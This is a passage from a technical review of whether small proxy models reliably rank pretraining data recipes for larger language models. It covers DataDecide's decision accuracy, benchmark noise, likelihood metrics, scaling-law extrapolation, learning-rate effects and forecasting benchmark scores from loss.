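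The recipes include web datasets such as C4 and DCLM-Baseline, versions of some of these with stricter or looser filters, and versions of the Dolma dataset without code, mathematics or Reddit posts. Only three blend the same two datasets in different proportions, so the experiment tests the choice of sources and filters more than small adjustments to a mixture.

Magnusson and colleagues ranked the recipes by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They treated the ranking at the largest size, averaged over three seeds, as the true order. Comparing single models with 150 million parameters gave the correct order for about 80% of pairs, using about 2% of the target's compute. Decision accuracy, the share of pairs ordered correctly, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's compute. At equal compute, a partly trained larger model predicted the order about as well as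 a fully trained smaller one.

The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and the rankings from the 150-million-parameter models were right for about 240 of them and wrong for about 60. Decision accuracy weights every error equally, whether the recipes differ by 0.1 points or by 10. The closest pairs are the easiest to misrank, and misranking them sacrifices the least performance, so the error count probably overstates the harm.

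Magnusson and colleagues don't report regret, but it can be roughly estimated. If proxy and target scores follow a joint normal distribution, a decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a correlation of 0.81. The best of 25 recipes would then be, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean target score, and the recipe with the highest proxy score about 1.6. If the recipes' target scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average regret is about 0.75 points. The developer would get about four-fifths of the improvement that a perfect choice offers over a random one.

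Real scores need not follow this distribution. If the best recipes are nearly tied, the proxy will often rank the wrong one first, but that recipe will score almost as well as the best. The error is larger when one recipe is far ahead of the rest. A developer can reduce the risk by testing several of the top-ranked recipes at a larger scale. In the example, testing proxy Y's top two recipes at the target size would show that A is better than C.

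### Noise in the target

Which recipe scores better sometimes changes between full-size runs with different seeds. In *DataDecide*, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was up to 2 points for some recipes on most tasks, even with 1 billion parameters.

Suppose that recipe A is truly 1 point better than recipe B on some task, and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The mean of three full-size runs per recipe puts A first about 73% of the time, and one extra full-size run per recipe puts A first about 64% of the time. The two comparisons therefore agree in only 56% of cases (0.73 × 0.64 + 0.27 × 0.36), so even a proxy identical to the target would predict the ranking of such pairs barely better than chance. If the true gap were 5 points, they would agree about 96% of the time. Averaging over ten benchmarks cancels some of the errors, so the ceiling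 on agreement is higher than for a single benchmark.

Scores also vary within a run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst recipes, and its noise as the standard deviation over a run's last few checkpoints, both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither measure did so alone.

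This ratio suggests some improvements that take little compute. Heineman and colleagues raised decision accuracy for 60-million-parameter proxies from 68.9% to 71.3% on an average of 30 tasks by averaging each model's last few checkpoints. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, using only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios improved decision accuracy by 2.6% over using the whole benchmark. Adding questions can therefore make a benchmark less useful for choosing data if they add mostly noise.

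### Which tasks and metrics give early warning

The 80% figure is for the average of ten tasks, and individual tasks differ widely. On ARC Easy, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the ranking with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest ending to a short passage, accuracy in the smallest models was almost useless for predicting the ranking, but predictions improved steadily beyond a certain level of compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted the ranking better than trivially were partly trained copies of the target models.

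The difficulty arises partly because accuracy discards information. If one recipe raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.25 while a wrong answer stays at 0.40, the model still picks the wrong answer and its accuracy doesn't change. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also scored the proxies with likelihood metrics, such as the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length.

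With these metrics, proxies using 0.01% of the target's compute ranked over 80% of pairs of recipes correctly on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. That much compute would train a 10-million-parameter model on about 1 billion tokens. The target models were still ranked by accuracy, so likelihoods from a small model helped predict which recipe would produce the better coding model, even though the small model couldn't write working code.

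The total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, worked about as well as the probability of the correct one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much relevant text a model was trained on, since even wrong answers tend to use the vocabulary of the subject. Metrics based on how much more likely the correct answer is than the wrong ones behaved more like accuracy. Both they and accuracy tended to overtake plain likelihood once the proxy had more than about a tenth of the target's compute.

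Likelihood did not help with the two mathematics benchmarks unless the researchers also ranked the target models by likelihood. *Signal and Noise* shows the effect of switching metrics at both sizes, using the *DataDecide* models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual metric | Decision accuracy, bits per byte of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
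| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| SocialIQA | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of 30 tasks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

On Minerva MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, small-run rankings by correct answers predict the order of recipes in larger models no better than a coin toss, but rankings by bits per byte mostly hold. A developer who relies on bits per byte assumes that the recipe with the better likelihood will also solve more problems. A later section covers this link and the other metrics for small proxies in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

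### Fitting curves or ranking at one size

A developer with results from several sizes can fit a scaling law for each recipe and rank the extrapolations. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions. Their default version has two steps:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

One formula predicts a task's loss from compute, and a second turns that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. None of the eight versions of this two-formula method gave better decisions than ranking data mixtures at a single model size for the same compute. When the fit included every size below 1 billion parameters, the default version's predictions of the target model's accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 points. A version with separate terms for parameters and tokens was off by 65 points, probably because all the models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the data could not separate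 the two terms.

Extrapolating from small runs can correct a wrong ranking, but it magnifies noise. Suppose recipe A's loss is 0.030 lower than B's at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 0.018 lower at 10¹⁹, and the gap shrinks by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. B is then ahead by 0.006 at 10²¹ FLOPs, even though A is ahead at 10¹⁹. A straight line through the two gaps predicts this correctly if the measurements are exact. But the extrapolated gap is three times the second measurement minus twice the first. If each measured gap has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.005, the extrapolated gap's standard deviation is √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.6 times as large, and the line picks B only 63% of the time.

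If the gap stays at 0.018 at every size, ranking at 10¹⁹ FLOPs is almost always right, while extrapolating a fitted line is right only 84% of the time. For pairs like these, fitting a line is more accurate than ranking by the small run only if more than about a fifth of the pairs cross between the proxy and the target. A more distant target makes both crossings and large extrapolation errors more likely.

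Fitting curves across model sizes also leaves less compute for the most informative proxy. For each recipe, training every size in *DataDecide* below the target takes nearly 80% of the compute needed to train the target, and most of that goes to the two largest proxies.

Magnusson and colleagues say that single-size ranking works well enough to imply that recipes' trends cross relatively little, but also that the fitted trends cross frequently. These claims could both be true if most crossings involve recipes with nearly equal scores, where a real crossing is hard to tell from noise. Better curve-fitting could still beat single-size ranking, which cannot predict crossings above the size it uses.

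*Meta Models* (2026) reports that a general-purpose prediction model had an average error of 1.62 points on these models when it used measurements from throughout training, compared with 2.51 points when it used only the endpoints. Its forecasts for the 1-billion-parameter models were still 2.44 points too low on average, although an error shared by every recipe would not affect their ranking. *Meta Models* also notes that the released benchmark results for the 750-million-parameter models stop after 41% of their planned training, which makes crossings near the target harder to study.

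### Other tests of rank invariance

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models on ten datasets and compared their losses on six test sets. The losses of 57-million-parameter models generally correlated highly with those of 760-million-parameter models, which used 175 times as much compute. The 40-million-parameter models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest, predicted the largest models' losses poorly on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. On HellaSwag, the small models' losses were informative even when their accuracy was no better than guessing, which agrees with *DataDecide*. Some of the ten datasets came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and differences this large between datasets are easier to detect than those between two reasonable mixtures.

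Tests that vary only the proportions show similar or better agreement. Chen, Murray and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of about 0.90. *Domain2Vec* (2025) describes models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters trained on six blends of web text and a knowledge-rich dataset. On each of 20 validation sets, the blends ranked in nearly the same order at both sizes, but that order varied considerably between validation sets. The test is coarse because neighboring blends differ by 20 percentage points.

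*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* reanalyzes the runs from *REGMIX* by repeatedly resampling the test mixtures. It finds that the high correlations in *REGMIX* are less certain at 1 billion parameters, where the test set was smallest, than for smaller models.

### Targets above 1 billion parameters

*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares public datasets by training models of four sizes on them, up to 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the main web datasets was broadly stable across sizes, with some exceptions. Nemotron-CC-HQ and DCLM, which are carefully filtered, led at every size, and the older Pile and SlimPajama came last. The gaps between datasets grew with model size, so the smallest models were the least informative.

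The strongest public evidence at a larger scale comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. The researchers trained 53 models per dataset, using up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs each, and fitted scaling laws to the models' benchmark accuracy. For one pool of web text, the laws predicted that a filter aimed at the benchmarks would give the highest accuracy, followed by DCLM's filter, the Nemotron-CC-HQ filter and no filter. The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about ten times the compute of the largest fitted runs. The average accuracies followed the predicted order, at 67.5%, 65.9%, 65.7% and 64.9%, although the 0.2-point gap between the DCLM and Nemotron-CC-HQ filters could be due to chance.

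As an earlier section described, the benchmark-aimed filter worked best at a looser setting as compute grew. It still outperformed rival methods, so small runs may be more dependable for choosing between methods than for tuning one.

Even at a fixed model size, a recipe's rank can depend on the choice of benchmarks. On another pool of text, the benchmark-aimed filter ranked first on the ten benchmarks it targeted but third on 39 others. A proxy that perfectly predicts the ranking on the ten targeted benchmarks would mislead a developer who cares about the other 39.

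Other tests at this scale compare a chosen recipe with a single alternative. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026), a selection method improved HellaSwag accuracy over random selection by 9.0 points at 1.2 billion parameters and by 8.4 points at 7 billion. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a mixture found with an 8-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned one in a late phase of training a 16-billion-parameter model. These results show that a recipe that works well in a smaller model can also work well in a larger one, but not whether the other candidates would keep their ranking.

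*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* reports that the best share of knowledge-rich text rises with model size, while the best shares of mathematics and code fall. If this holds generally, mixtures chosen using small proxy models will consistently contain too much mathematics and code for larger models.

### The distance to a frontier run

The largest *DataDecide* models have 1.18 billion non-embedding parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI training, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The table compares that estimate with the largest target models in the public tests. The compute figures follow from parameter and token counts.

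| Test | Largest target | Compute (FLOPs) | Recipes compared at that size | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DataDecide* | 1.18 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 7 × 10²⁰ | 25 | 700,000 |
| *Open-sci-ref-0.02* | 1.7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 3 × 10²¹ | at least 7 | 160,000 |
| *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* | 7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 4 × 10²¹ | 2 | 120,000 |
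| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | 7 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 4 and 5, on two pools of text | 8,300 |

Tests with more compute per model tend to compare fewer recipes. *DataDecide* has 300 pairs of recipes at its target size, while the 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens form only 16 pairs within their two pools. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the gap in compute between those models and the public tests widens unless the tests grow as quickly.

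Developers can cross the gap in several steps. Meta's largest scaling-law runs for Llama 3 used about 3,800 times less compute than the target model. Reflection's largest test models had about a quarter of Beam's active parameters, so if they were trained on the same number of tokens per parameter as Beam, the compute gap was about 15-fold. In *DataDecide*, the step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is about a 50-fold increase in compute. The 80% figure is therefore most relevant to developers whose proxies are within a few orders of magnitude of the target.

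The 80% figure is hard to adjust for a larger gap between proxy and target. *DataDecide* keeps the target fixed and shrinks the proxy, so its smaller proxies are both further from the target and worse at the tasks. A 1-billion-parameter proxy for a frontier model would be far from its target but fairly capable, and no public experiment has tested that combination. The gap between the largest *DataDecide* model and Grok 4 is also wider than the gap between the smallest and largest *DataDecide* models, which is a factor of about 80,000.

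Fitted trends can also give impossible answers when extrapolated this far. The 7-billion-parameter filtering study found that the best percentage of text to keep followed 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25, where C is training compute. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and about 22% at 10²³. It reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵, close to Llama 3's compute, and 189% at Grok 4's. The researchers chose this form because it was simple and warned that another curve might fit better at extreme scales, but they could not tell which one from such small runs.

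## How training settings change the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues trained every *DataDecide* recipe with the same settings at a given model size, as most researchers do when they compare data. This keeps the data as the only difference between runs, but different data can need different settings, so a shared setting may suit one recipe better than another. Developers will tune the target run to the recipe they choose, and a recipe that lost under the shared settings might have won with settings tuned to it.

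The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each training step. The optimizer moves them in the opposite direction to the gradient, which is the direction that raises the training loss fastest. Developers also choose the batch size, which is the amount of text used for each step, and the weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero.

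### Each recipe at its own best

Wang and colleagues argue that developers should look for the recipe with the lowest loss after tuning:

best recipe = the i that minimizes [min over λ of L(i, λ)]

Here L(i, λ) is the target model's validation loss when it trains on recipe i with settings λ. Most experiments train a proxy on every recipe with the same settings λ₀. Wang and colleagues note that the exponential mixing law, RegMix and AutoScale also do this, so the loss surfaces fitted to those runs may favor mixtures that happen to suit λ₀.

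The best learning rate also depends on the size of the run. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that, at a fixed batch size, the best rate falls roughly as N^−0.54 × D^−0.25, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would need about a sixth of the learning rate. *The Magic Correlations* (2026), a study of nine pretraining mixtures, lists a rate of 0.001 for both its 240-million-parameter and its 1-billion-parameter models, which trained for the same number of steps. If the OpenEuroLLM exponents apply to these models, the larger model's best rate is a little under half the smaller one's, so 0.001 cannot be best for both.

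Whether the best learning rate also depends on the data is less settled. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes what it calls a universal law, which gives the best learning rate from the number of parameters and tokens alone. If the law were exactly right, all recipes would share one best rate at a given model size and token count, and comparing them at that rate would be fair. Wang and colleagues found cases where the best rate differs between recipes.

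### Two reversals

Wang and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models on DCLM-Baseline and on a more strictly deduplicated variant, using two similar learning rates, both typical in practice. DCLM's filter drops a document if, for example, more than 15% of its characters belong to repeated five-word sequences. The variant lowers that limit to 8% and also tightens the limits for longer sequences. At the lower learning rate, the original DCLM gave a lower loss on the Pile and higher accuracy on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter variant did better.

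A developer who tried only one of the two rates would not have seen that the result depended on the rate. Even a developer who tried both couldn't tell from the reversal which dataset is better, because that depends on how each dataset performs at its own best rate.

The other case involves six blends of RedPajama-V2 web text. The documents had been sorted by how predictable they were to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia, and the more predictable ones made up between 50% and 100% of each blend. In models with 1 billion parameters, blends with more predictable text needed higher learning rates. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻³, the 70% blend looked best, but after the learning rate was tuned, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than the 50% blend's. Rates below 10⁻³ gave the correct order. This case is less worrying than the first, because 3 × 10⁻³ is three to ten times the rates that Wang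 and colleagues treat as standard.

### Why a higher learning rate can reverse the order

A calculation for a single training step shows how this happens. Suppose a step on recipe i moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_i, where η is the learning rate and g_i is the gradient of the training loss. Let v be the gradient of the validation loss and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. By a second-order Taylor expansion, the validation loss changes by

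Δ_i ≈ −ηa_i + (η²/2)b_i, where a_i = v·g_i and b_i = g_iᵀHg_i

The first-order term measures gradient alignment. It is large when a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss. The second-order term measures curvature, and when b_i is positive, a long step gains less than the gradient suggests. The difference between two recipes is

Δ_i − Δ_j ≈ −η(a_i − a_j) + (η²/2)(b_i − b_j)

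Halving the learning rate η halves the first term (alignment) and quarters the second (curvature), so the recipe with better alignment ranks higher at low learning rates. If recipe i has both better alignment and more curvature than recipe j, their order reverses once η exceeds 2(a_i − a_j)/(b_i − b_j).

In an invented example, recipe A has a = 1.0 and b = 1,000, and recipe B has a = 0.9 and b = 600. Their ranking reverses at η = 5 × 10⁻⁴.

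| Learning rate | Fall in loss, recipe A (× 10⁻⁴) | Fall in loss, recipe B (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.55 | 2.43 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.20 | 4.32 |
| Each recipe's best (A: 10⁻³, B: 1.5 × 10⁻³) | 5.00 | 6.75 |

In practice, each step uses a random batch, so the gradient is noisy. This adds tr(HΣ)/n to b_i on average, where Σ is the noise covariance and n is the batch size. Recipes with noisier gradients therefore lose more at high learning rates.

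Based on this argument, Wang and colleagues propose training every proxy at a very low learning rate. But the last row of the table shows a gap in the argument: the low rate picks A, although B is better after tuning. The best rate for a single step is a/b, which lowers the loss by a²/(2b). Tuning therefore ranks recipes by a²/b, while a very low rate ranks them by a alone. The calculation explains why the ranking stops changing at low rates, but full training runs are needed to test whether that ranking matches the tuned one.

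### The test on 23 recipes

Wang and colleagues ran this test on 23 recipes: ten versions of the Pile with different domains or proportions, three public web datasets, the six RedPajama-V2 blends and four stricter versions of DCLM. Their proxies were GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with 70 million to 125 million parameters. The main targets were GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and Pythia-1B. They tuned the target for each recipe over 72 combinations of six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight decay values. The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs.

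With standard learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³, the Spearman correlation between the proxies' ranking and the tuned GPT-2 Large ranking was below 0.75. With rates below 10⁻⁴, it was above 0.92 for all three families. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, the proxies put at most 78% of pairs in the correct order at the standard rates and at least 88% at the lower rates. *DataDecide* reported 80%, which is close to the 78% here, so the ordinary protocol did about as well in both studies.

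The correlation between the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model and Pythia-1B rose above 0.95. The paper gives the learning rate for this result as 10⁻⁵ in the introduction but 10⁻⁶ in a figure caption. The difference probably matters little, because Wang and colleagues recommend any rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, and both rates gave correlations above 0.95 in a separate test with Pythia-70M.

When a developer tried only the standard-rate proxies' top few recipes on the target model, the best of them could have a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe overall. Low-rate proxies consistently left a smaller gap. They also improved the rankings on nearly all of the Pile's domains and the benchmarks, whereas standard-rate proxies had correlations near or below zero in many domains.

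At low learning rates, the other settings had little effect on the ranking. The correlation stayed above 0.90 across batch sizes from 32 to 256 and weight decays from 0.001 to 1. In a smaller test with 14 recipes, it stayed above 0.85 when Wang and colleagues raised the training length from 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. Random seeds affected the rankings less, and 27% of Pythia-70M's training steps were enough to rank the recipes well.

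A further experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the role of gradient alignment. They summed the alignment over the first 2,000 training steps and compared it with the tuned target's ranking. The correlation was about 0.88 even at high learning rates, where the correlation for the proxy's loss was below 0.4.

These results are strong for targets of up to 1 billion parameters, but the choice of validation data favors the method. A low-rate proxy mostly measures how closely the training data resemble the validation data, and the main validation set was the Pile, which was also the source of ten of the 23 recipes. The method could do worse when a developer wants a skill that the model learns only after long training. Wang and colleagues also never repeated data, so the test doesn't show whether low learning rates help with the repetition mismatch described earlier.

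The fully tuned target is an idealization too. A developer who can do only one large run cannot try 72 combinations of settings, and has to extrapolate the settings from smaller models as well.

### What the theorem covers

Wang and colleagues also prove that low learning rates preserve rankings in random-feature models. These are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random initial values while training adjusts the second. Take two training distributions whose best achievable validation losses differ. If the network's width m and the number of steps T are large enough, then any learning rate in the range

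c₀/T ≤ η ≤ min(αnm, η_max)

gives a lower expected validation loss on the distribution with the lower best achievable loss. Here n is the batch size, and c₀, α and η_max are positive constants that the theorem does not specify. "Best achievable" refers to the limit of infinite width, which stands in for a large, well-tuned target.

The lower limit on η matters because, with too low a rate or too few steps, the network stays close to its starting point and the theorem does not cover its ranking. The proof relies on the network nearly fitting its training data, while the Taylor argument concerns a single step. The low-rate proxies fall between these cases, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training at such rates converges too slowly to produce a usable model.

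The theorem also assumes a squared-error loss, plain stochastic gradient descent and exactly one correct output for each input. Language models train all their layers, minimize a logarithmic loss, usually use a more elaborate optimizer, and predict text in which many next words are possible. The theorem requires each training distribution to cover every possible input, and a recipe with no code would violate the equivalent condition for text. The proof therefore makes the experimental results more plausible but cannot show that they will hold for a frontier model.

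Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the learning rate from the one-step calculation, and they can estimate it within minutes from a partly trained model. They find that simply using a rate 10 to 100 times lower than the standard one usually works. Rounding errors limit how low the rate can go, because in 32-bit arithmetic an update below about 10⁻⁷ disappears when added to a parameter near 1.

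### Tuning small models thoroughly

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, recommend the opposite approach to unreliable small runs: tuning them much more. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. At each size, they drew random combinations of seven settings, including learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and kept the best results.

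With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit one reliably. A law appeared with 64, but it extrapolated poorly. It was accurate only with 256. Other choices, such as how to count parameters, mattered much less.

Small models need this much tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. To have about a 73% chance of finding one this good would therefore take four random tries at the larger size and 16 at the smaller. A margin of 0.1 bits is still far too coarse for comparing good recipes, which in *Olmix* differed by as little as 0.002 bits per byte.

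The search is practical because small models take little compute to train. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so one 1-billion-parameter run uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters or 65,536 at 4 million. Training 256 combinations at each of the four small sizes takes about a third as much compute as that one run. Doing this for 23 recipes would take about as much as eight 1-billion-parameter runs.

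### How tuning errors affect extrapolation

Poor tuning at small sizes can also make a recipe look as if it will scale well. Lourie and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the loss follows a power law with a known floor, so a developer can fit a straight line to the logarithm of the loss. With four sizes, each double the last, the errors have weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 in the prediction for the next doubling, from the smallest size to the largest. Undertuning the smallest model makes its loss too high, and the negative weight makes the predicted loss of the large model too low. If shared settings suit a recipe badly only at the smallest size, that recipe will appear to improve faster with scale than it does.

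As the previous section explained, longer extrapolations magnify errors more. If the four errors are independent and equally large, the prediction's error is 1.2 times that of a single measurement when the parameter count doubles once, and about 2.9 times when it doubles five times, from 34 million to about 1.1 billion.

In practice the floor is unknown, which makes long extrapolation even less reliable. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to independent samples of their small runs. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely, and at large scales the prediction depends mostly on the floor. The same problem arose when they compared two placements of the normalization layers. In the fitted curves, one design eventually overtook the other if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

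This is a greater problem when comparing data. Two designs trained on the same text might plausibly have the same floor, but two data recipes may have different floors on a given validation set, so a developer cannot safely remove the uncertainty by assuming they share one.

### Choosing between the two remedies

It is hard to combine the two remedies, a low learning rate and thorough tuning. A proxy trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ may rank recipes well, but its loss is far above the best it could reach, so it is no use for fitting the scaling laws that Lourie and colleagues describe. Thorough tuning produces losses that a developer can extrapolate, at least over short distances, but it takes many more runs.

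Wang and colleagues claim their remedy fixes comparisons of data, and they tested it on 23 recipes. Lourie and colleagues used only one dataset, FineWeb-Edu, and limit their claim to changes of model with the data held fixed. They do so because changing the data can break the link between loss and capability, as the next section explains. Lourie and colleagues show that small models are easy to mistune, but their results don't show that tuning each recipe would improve the ranking.

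Imperfect training settings are less likely to change the ranking when the recipes' effects differ greatly. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) compares adding text in another language with tuning the learning rate and weight decay as ways of coping with scarce text in one language. Adding text worked better, and it improved validation loss as much as having two to three times as much distinct text in the scarce language.

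A direct test would rank the same recipes using proxies trained at one standard learning rate, at one low rate, and at the best of several rates for each recipe. Researchers would then tune the target separately for each recipe and compare the decision accuracy and regret of the three rankings. Wang and colleagues have already done much of this work, since they tuned their 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on all 23 recipes. They report that its low-rate losses correlate strongly with its tuned losses, but not whether the tuned losses would have ranked the recipes better than the low-rate losses did for the larger targets.

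The comparison should give each method equal compute. Tuning 23 proxies of 125 million parameters over all 72 combinations would take as much compute as 26 runs at 1 billion parameters, more than training every recipe once at that size. Trying only the six learning rates would take about as much as two such runs. With that much compute, the low-rate method could instead use proxies of about 300 million parameters, which might help more than tuning.

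The most informative pairs would be those that the low-rate and tuned proxies rank in opposite orders, like A and B in the example. If the tuned proxies rank most of these pairs correctly, tuning each recipe is worth the extra runs. The test should also include mixtures that repeat scarce data. A model that learns slowly probably memorizes slowly too, so a low-rate proxy could fail to show the harm from repetition even if it repeats the data as many times as the target does.

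## From loss to benchmark scores

Both remedies in the previous section aim to rank recipes correctly by validation loss. Developers want models that answer questions and write working code, so they also have to predict benchmark scores from loss. The relationship between loss and scores depends on the training data, which is what a mixture experiment varies.

### The two-step method

Developers commonly forecast a benchmark score with the two-step method that Magnusson and colleagues tried. They fit a power law to predict loss from compute, then a logistic (S-shaped) curve to predict accuracy from loss. Predicting loss first helps because loss keeps falling with compute even while small models score no better than guessing. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) applies this method to models of up to about 1 billion parameters to compare web datasets.

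Some developers predict benchmark scores from the loss on general text. Others use task loss, the loss on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. Meta used task loss for Llama 3, and *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) also uses it.

Suppose small models give these invented fits for a benchmark with four answer options per question:

L(C) = 0.40 + 0.60 × (C/10²⁰)^−0.15

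Acc(L) = 0.25 + 0.70/(1 + e^(20(L − 0.65)))

L is the task loss in bits per byte. A model that guesses scores 25%, and the curve levels off at 95%.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Accuracy | Accuracy if the loss forecast is 0.02 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.000 | 25.1% | 25.0% |
| 10²¹ | 0.825 | 27.1% | 26.4% |
| 10²² | 0.701 | 43.6% | 38.7% |
| 10²³ | 0.613 | 72.4% | 65.9% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.551 | 86.6% | 83.1% |

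The error in loss has almost no effect on the forecast at 10²⁰ FLOPs but lowers it by 6.5 points at 10²³. The curve is steepest at its midpoint, where each 0.01 change in loss changes accuracy by 3.5 points. Even an error of 1.3%, the average for Shukor and colleagues' joint mixing law, would shift the forecast at 10²³ FLOPs by about 2.4 points, more than the 1.6-point gap between the two best filters in the 7-billion-parameter test described earlier.

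The logistic curve can also be wrong. Suppose the developer has proxies only at 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs. A curve that levels off at 60%, with its midpoint at a loss of 0.685, fits their accuracies to within 0.1 percentage points, but it predicts 57.8% at 10²⁴ FLOPs instead of 86.6%. The developer can therefore tell almost nothing about where the curve levels off from proxies that barely beat guessing.

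*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports both problems. It could not fit a useful curve to accuracies that were all near zero. Anchoring the curve with measurements from other models gave a good fit, but the power law for bits per byte had small errors over long extrapolations, and the accuracy forecasts were very sensitive to them.

The method can work well over shorter extrapolations. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits both steps separately for 17 tasks and combines the results into a forecast of CORE, a score that covers 22 tasks. For a held-out model trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, the forecast was 0.3837 and the measured score was 0.3865. The compared runs share one logistic curve per task, so models trained on different corpora would get the same predicted accuracy if they had the same task loss. The held-out test compared architectures,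 so it doesn't show whether the shared curve still fits when the training data changes.

One can also fit accuracy to compute without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports average errors below 3 points for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run. It excluded from the fit every run that scored less than 5 points above guessing. That rule would discard both small proxies in the example above.

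Accuracy on generative tasks, where a model must write out its answer, is especially hard to forecast. Heineman and colleagues used models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. The relative error was 1.4% on HellaSwag, but 23.6% on the coding benchmark MBPP and 38.6% on GSM8K. Loss on the correct answers, measured in bits per byte, was easier to predict, with errors of 1.0% on MBPP and 5.9% on GSM8K. The loss and accuracy errors are not directly comparable, because a 1% error in loss can mean a much larger error in accuracy.

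### Equal loss on the same data

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that logistic laws that use general validation loss assume this one average is enough to predict performance on every task. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how the models being compared differ.

Some of the evidence comes from comparing losses with each other. If a model's losses on two datasets both follow power laws in compute, then L_x = E_x + A_x C^−a and L_y = E_y + A_y C^−b. Eliminating C gives

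L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

with κ = b/a. Brandfonbrener and colleagues introduced shifted power laws of this kind in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024). They had in mind a developer who has already fitted a scaling law and done a large run on one dataset, and wants to know how another dataset would have performed. A few runs on the new dataset are enough to relate its losses to the old ones, and the developer can then reuse the old scaling law. In one test the new dataset was ProofPile 2, a collection of mathematical text, with only eight small runs. The researchers report that this approach can predict better than a separate scaling law fitted to the new runs alone.

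Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what determines the curve relating a model's loss on general text to its loss on benchmark answers. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints, many from their own models of about 400 million parameters, and changed one part of the training at a time. Changing the pretraining data shifted the whole curve. Changing the tokenizer had a minor effect, and so did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Model size, context length, learning rate and weight decay had almost no effect on the curve, and changing them only moved models along it.

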